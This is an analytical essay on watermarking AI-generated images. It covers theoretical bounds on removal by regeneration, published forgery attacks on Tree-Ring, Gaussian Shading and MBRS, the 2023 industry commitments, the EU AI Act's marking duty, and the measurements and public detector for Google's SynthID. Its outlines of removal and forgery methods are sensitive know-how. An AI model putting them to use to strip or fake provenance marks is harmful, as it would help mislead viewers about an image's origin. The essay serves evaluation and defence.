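Two proofs from 2023 explain why regeneration is so effective against faint watermarks. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who encodes the image, adds random noise and rebuilds the image. They assume the watermark shifts the pixel values by a total distance of at most $\Delta$, and that the encoder magnifies this distance by a factor of at most $L$. The encoded versions of the marked and unmarked images are then at most $L\Delta$ apart.

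Adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ turns these two points into overlapping bell curves. Rebuilding the picture can't restore information that the noise has destroyed, so every possible detector obeys the limit

$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, noise as large as $L\Delta$ limits detection to 1.8%. If the noise is a third of that size, the limit is 46%, and at a fifth it is 97%, which hardly constrains the detector.

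Removing a stronger mark takes more noise, which also destroys more of the picture. The proof covers StegaStamp in principle, but StegaStamp's strong pattern makes $\Delta$, the difference between the marked and unmarked images, large. The proof largely doesn't cover Tree-Ring, because the marked image can have a different layout from the one the generator would have made without the mark. The limit on detection also doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt picture will look good, because its quality depends on the generator.

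A watermark that the proof doesn't cover isn't necessarily robust. Zhao and colleagues found that Tree-Ring resisted regeneration, but An and colleagues found that a single regeneration pass seriously reduced detection. The proof is compatible with both results because it sets no minimum on how well such a watermark survives. The strict false alarm rate in WAVES probably explains part of the disagreement.

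*Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025) contains a related proof that an ideal diffusion regeneration can erase all information about the hidden message, so the decoder can only guess. Real generators aren't ideal and can leave much of this information intact, as StegaStamp's survival in WAVES illustrates.

The other 2023 proof, by Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, concerns the trade-off between missed marks and false alarms. It compares the whole collection of marked images with the whole collection of unmarked ones. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between them, the smallest average change that would turn one collection into the other. If the attacker adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and then removes it with a diffusion model, the two error rates satisfy, in simplified notation,

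$$e_{\text{miss}} + e_{\text{false}} \ge 1 - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When $\sigma$ equals $W$, the errors add up to at least 62%. A detector that almost never raises a false alarm must then miss more than 60% of the marked images. A lower threshold would catch more of them but wrongly flag more unmarked ones.

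This proof also assumes that the watermark makes only a small change. When $W$ is large compared with the noise, the limit is close to zero and rules out very little. For watermarks that make large changes, Saberi and colleagues instead guided the attack with a detector they built themselves. WAVES adopted this approach with mixed results. Neither proof shows that every possible watermark can be removed.

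### Forging a mark

A watermark can survive every edit and still be poor evidence of origin if other people can copy it. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* uses "robustness" for the ability to survive edits and "security" for protection against forgery, and WAVES mainly measured robustness.

Müller and colleagues forged Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading marks using a single marked image and a different generator from the one that made it. They used their generator to estimate the marked image's starting noise, then either adjusted an existing picture to match that noise or generated a new picture from it. The noise already contained the watermark, so they didn't need to have the key or, unlike the attackers in WAVES, to work out its values.

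The table shows how often the real detector accepted the forgeries. The figures for existing pictures come from the strongest version of the attack, and those for new pictures come from one attempt per marked image.

| Generator of the marked image | Tree-Ring, existing picture | Tree-Ring, new picture | Gaussian Shading, existing picture | Gaussian Shading, new picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, anime version | 1.00 | 0.896 | 1.00 | 0.983 |
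| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.99 | 0.968 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.84 | 0.875 | 0.96 | 0.934 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.23 | 0.128 | 0.95 | 0.656 |

The attackers used the ordinary version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the first row is the easiest case. Forgery worked better when the two generators had similar autoencoders. This supports the warning in WAVES about public VAEs and extends it from removal to forgery. But a private VAE is only a partial defence, because most Gaussian Shading forgeries worked even against FLUX.1, whose autoencoder is very different.

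Forgers can also frame a particular user. With 100,000 possible users, the detector attributed every Gaussian Shading forgery it accepted to the user whose image the attacker had copied. In WAVES, the attempt to get images attributed to a chosen user had done no better than chance.

The Tree-Ring figures are based on a 1% false alarm rate, ten times the rate in WAVES. A stricter detector would reject some of these forgeries. But Müller and colleagues found that the readings from forged images overlapped with those from genuine marked images after ordinary edits such as added noise, so a threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject many genuine images. Removal was still easier than forgery in the hardest case, FLUX.1, where the removal attack defeated Tree-Ring every time and the strongest forgery attack on existing pictures succeeded only 23% of the time.

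Tamim and colleagues, a student group, repeated the Tree-Ring forgery on a free online computing service. The detector accepted five of six forged images as watermarked, along with all six genuinely watermarked images and none of the six unwatermarked ones. Six trials with one key are too few to establish the attack's success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. But the results show that people other than the original researchers can carry out the attack without expensive hardware.

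Post-processing watermarks are open to forgery too. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) estimated the hidden pattern from one marked image and added it to others. For MBRS, one of the two weaker watermarks that An and colleagues tested later, the real decoder then read 83% of the bits as intended. With a 256-bit message, about 60% is enough for detection at a 0.1% false alarm rate. TrustMark largely resisted the forgery, with 61% of bits read as intended, possibly because its decoder depends more on the image's content. Souček and colleagues did not test StegaStamp.

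They recommend training decoders to reject a pattern from a different picture. *Reject and Report* (2026) takes a similar idea further with a watermark that also carries information about the image's content. When someone copies the watermark to another picture, the mismatch lets the detector report a forgery instead of just finding no valid watermark.

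## What does this mean for developers' promises to mark AI images?

The leading AI companies promised in 2023 to make their images identifiable, and EU law has required it since August 2026. Both the promise and the law call for "robust" marking without saying what a mark has to survive. A good watermark can survive ordinary sharing and editing, but WAVES and the later tests give little reason to expect it to survive a determined attempt to remove it.

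### What companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". They also agreed to provide tools for checking whether content came from their own systems. Eight more companies, including Adobe, Nvidia and Stability, joined in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

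The commitments set no test or threshold, and the phrase "or both" allows a company to rely on metadata alone. For images, they cover only models more powerful than DALL-E 2 and other models available at the time, and only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark. The mark should name the service or model that made the image but needn't name the user. Attacks in WAVES harmed user identification more than detection, so leaving out the user makes the promise easier to keep.

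Two other texts from the period are no stricter. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections, agreeing to work towards attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-generated media. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which An and colleagues cite, described watermarks as typically difficult to remove without specifying how difficult. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes the White House commitments as defunct too.

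### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image, audio, video or text generators to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that older systems had until 2 December 2026. That extension comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. In October, OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU, citing the AI Act.

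The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is based on the view that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for images. Companies that sign it must therefore use at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They may add the watermark during or after generation. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the law but isn't conclusive proof.

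The code also allows a company to use a different technique, even a single one, if it can prove with recognised benchmarks that the technique works at least as well. But the code describes such benchmarks as still to come, so in June 2026 neither WAVES nor any other benchmark was recognised. Until one is, companies may rely on documented internal testing, which the authorities can review.

Internal testing could again produce results that look good but can't be compared, which is the problem WAVES set out to solve. Requiring an "imperceptible watermark" would not by itself ensure robustness. Stable Signature and StegaStamp both fit that description, yet after one regeneration pass, only 0.1% of Stable Signature's marks were still detectable, compared with 94% of StegaStamp's. Much depends on how closely the authorities examine the tests, and a shared benchmark would make that easier. It could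 also help them decide what is "technically feasible", since a company would struggle to argue that no watermark can survive an edit if a competitor's does.

### Why metadata needs a second layer

The metadata layer is usually Content Credentials, the labels defined by the C2PA standard. The company attaches a record of how the image was made and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature to see whether the record has changed, and a forger would need the key to sign a false one. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the company's checking service accepts a record only if it is valid, names OpenAI as the issuer and states that AI generated the content.

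Signed metadata is hard to fake but easy to lose. Mantzarlis stripped the metadata many services use for labelling just by saving an AI-generated video to a laptop and uploading it to another platform. Cropping also defeated the labels. OpenAI says that resizing, taking a screenshot or changing the file format can also break the metadata.

The EU code is meant to slow this loss. Signatories whose systems transform existing files must keep the files' metadata marks where they can. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that they must also forbid users to strip metadata on purpose. A ban in the terms of service may deter a business customer, but it won't stop someone who plans to deceive people.

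Watermarks and metadata have nearly opposite strengths. Watermarks can survive cropping and screenshots, but researchers have copied several kinds onto images that never had them. Using both protects well against accidental loss of the label. It protects much less against an attacker, who can quickly delete the metadata and then has only the watermark to remove.

### SynthID: what Google built and measured

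Several large companies now rely on SynthID to keep their promises to mark AI images. Gowal and colleagues chose a post-processing design mainly so that one watermark could cover all of Google's present and future generators. A watermark tied to a particular model would need a new detector for each model. Detection also has to use little compute, because they expect it to run far more often than marking, eventually on most images shared online. Tree-Ring's detector would need a lot of compute at that scale because it has to run the diffusion process backwards.

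The encoder $f$ and detector $g$ learn together. In slightly simplified form, the training looks for the pair that solves

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),\text{marked}) + \ell(g(\tau(x)),\text{unmarked})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,f(x)) \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is an image, $\tau$ is a randomly chosen edit, $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and $d$ is the visible difference made by the mark, which must stay below $\epsilon$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and edits. But an attacker would look for the most harmful edit rather than choose one at random. Security would require training against that worst case, which Gowal and colleagues describe as a largely unsolved problem.

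They set a more modest goal of making attacks too expensive to run at scale for people without inside access to the system. They considered attackers who want to remove a mark, forge one, change the hidden message or steal the networks. To hinder forgery, they made each mark depend on the picture that carries it, so that a mark copied to another picture should fail. They also explored looking up suspect images in a database of compact descriptions of generated images. Such a search might still find an image after regeneration, since the picture looks almost the same, but it requires storage and produces more false matches as the database grows.

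Google DeepMind made the published measurements itself, using SynthID-O, a variant for outside partners. Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 ordinary edits, first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting. The table shows detection rates at the severe setting, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. WAM (Watermark Anything), a watermark from Meta, came second overall.

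| Type of edit | SynthID-O | StegaStamp | WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 edits | 99.7% | 67% | 83% |
| Spatial | 99.97% | 15–16% | 76% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.8% | 84% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Combinations | 98.1% | 27–28% | 56% |

StegaStamp again did very well against noise and colour changes but badly when the picture's geometry changed, which agrees with its weakness to rotation in WAVES. SynthID-O also uses an encoder and a detector, so the weakness seems to come from StegaStamp's training and not from that design. In a study with outside raters, StegaStamp added more visible flaws than any other watermark tested, and SynthID-O added the fewest.

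The average is high enough to leave little room for a failure on any one edit. If each edit counts equally and every miss came from a single edit, the detector would still have found about 92% of the marks after that edit.

Even so, the test was favourable to SynthID. The team that built it chose the edits and had trained the networks on a wide range of edits, probably including many of those in the test. The images were all photographs, which Gowal and colleagues consider the most likely source of misinformation, so the test left out the logos and pixel art that they found hard to mark.

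The larger gap concerns deliberate removal. Gowal and colleagues write that they made SynthID robust to weak regeneration models, such as VAEs, but their main results cover only the 30 edits. They give no figures for diffusion regeneration, the attack under which the watermarks in WAVES differed most. StegaStamp's result against that attack is encouraging for watermarks of this type, though newer generators have damaged them more. The 99.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how well SynthID resists someone trying to remove the mark.

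Any watermark also becomes more vulnerable over time. A company can keep improving its detector, but it can't change the mark on an image that has already left its servers, so a mark added in 2026 will have to withstand attacks that use image generators from 2030.

### The public detector

Google announced SynthID in August 2023, a month after the White House commitments, but its standalone detector was open only to selected testers until October 2026. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site now recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Only three of the fifteen companies that made the commitments in 2023 are on that list. Others may mark their images in ways this detector can't read; Microsoft, for example, has published its own watermark.

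A company on the list may mark only some of its output. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May 2026, and its earlier images have metadata at most. Nvidia's partnership began with videos from one model, Cosmos, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*.

Google's count of watermarked images and videos had passed 100 billion by May 2026, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). By October it had reached 180 billion pieces of content, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026). If the two counts are comparable, that is more than half a billion new items a day. People make about a million checks a day across Google's tools, so they probably check only a tiny fraction of what Google and its partners mark.

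The site won't close that gap, because its terms ban bulk checking by software. A mark helps viewers who already doubt an image and check it. It helps everyone else only if a platform runs the detector and shows them the result.

The limits serve a security purpose, because a public detector gives attackers the kind of feedback that teams in Erasing the Invisible got from their leaderboard. Google requires an account and caps daily use. OpenAI limits the rate of requests to its service, forbids repeated queries meant to defeat the watermark, and reports only whether it found the mark, not how strongly. These measures slow attackers, but a patient attacker could still learn something from each answer.

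Simons writes that a SynthID mark almost guarantees that AI generated the file. According to Rijo, Google says only that the file was likely generated *or edited* with AI. Retouching a genuine photograph with a Google tool may therefore produce a marked picture of a real event. False alarms also happen, though Google calls them very rare. Rijo found no error rates in the detector's documentation.

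### Is a removable watermark worth having?

Sceptics can argue that a promise about deception matters most for images made to deceive, but that marking mostly catches people who weren't hiding anything. People who want to deceive will use whatever attack works best, and WAVES found an effective one for each watermark without giving the attacker any knowledge of the system. Regeneration or blur worked against Stable Signature, cropping against Tree-Ring and rotation against StegaStamp. With more effort, the winners of Erasing the Invisible removed nearly all the marks they attacked.

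Defenders of watermarking reply that hardly anyone attacks the images they share. People crop them, compress them and take screenshots, which is enough to destroy metadata. In WAVES, nearly all of Stable Signature's marks survived cropping, and nearly all marks of every type survived changes to brightness or contrast. Tree-Ring's result for cropping shows that not every watermark survives everyday edits, but Google's figures suggest that a company can build one that does.

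Much of the disagreement comes from counting different images. Suppose someone attacks one marked image in a hundred and always succeeds, while the detector finds 99% of the rest. The detector then finds 98% of all marked images but none of the attacked ones. The 98% figure matters to a platform that wants to label most AI pictures in its feed, or to a company that wants to keep them out of its training data. A journalist checking a suspicious picture of a politician needs to know the detection rate for attacked images.

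An imperfect watermark is useful for labelling AI images in bulk, so developers can reasonably rely on it for their 2023 commitment to help users recognise AI content, but not for a promise that deceptive images will be identifiable. Its usefulness for bulk labelling also depends on attacks staying rare. The share of images attacked today may be low, but it could rise, because regeneration attacks need no special access and one person could package them as an app for others to use.

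### When the detector finds nothing

Some AI images have no watermark. A person can run an open model on a home computer and skip the watermarking step, as the public release of Stable Diffusion allowed. The EU's marking requirement applies to companies that provide AI systems, and it doesn't cover images made before the rules applied. Someone who plans to deceive can choose a generator that adds no watermark, which is easier than trying to remove one.

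For this reason, a failed search for a watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Let $p$ be the share of images that come from AI, $c$ the share of those that carry a mark the detector knows, and $r$ the share of such marks that it still finds. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that an image is AI-generated when the detector finds nothing is

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{no mark found}) = \frac{p\,(1 - cr)}{1 - p\,c\,r}$$

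As a made-up example, suppose that half of the images on a site come from AI, 60% of those carry a known mark, and the detector finds 95% of the marks. An image with no detected mark still has a 30% chance of being AI-generated. A watermark that nobody could remove would lower this only to 29%. If 95% of the AI images carried a known mark and the detector still found 95% of the marks, the chance would fall to 9%. Once a watermark is fairly robust, getting more generators to use one can therefore matter much more than making it stronger.

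Google and OpenAI rightly caution users about negative results. Google warns on its site that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI, and OpenAI tells users to treat it as "an absence of detected evidence, not proof that the content is human-created". That distinction can easily be lost in a short on-screen message, especially when the person checking hopes the picture is genuine.

Better evidence that a photograph is genuine would be a record of its origin, such as signed metadata that the camera attaches when it takes the picture. C2PA supports such records as well as labels for AI images. But a photograph can lose its record as easily as an AI image can, and most real photographs have never had one.
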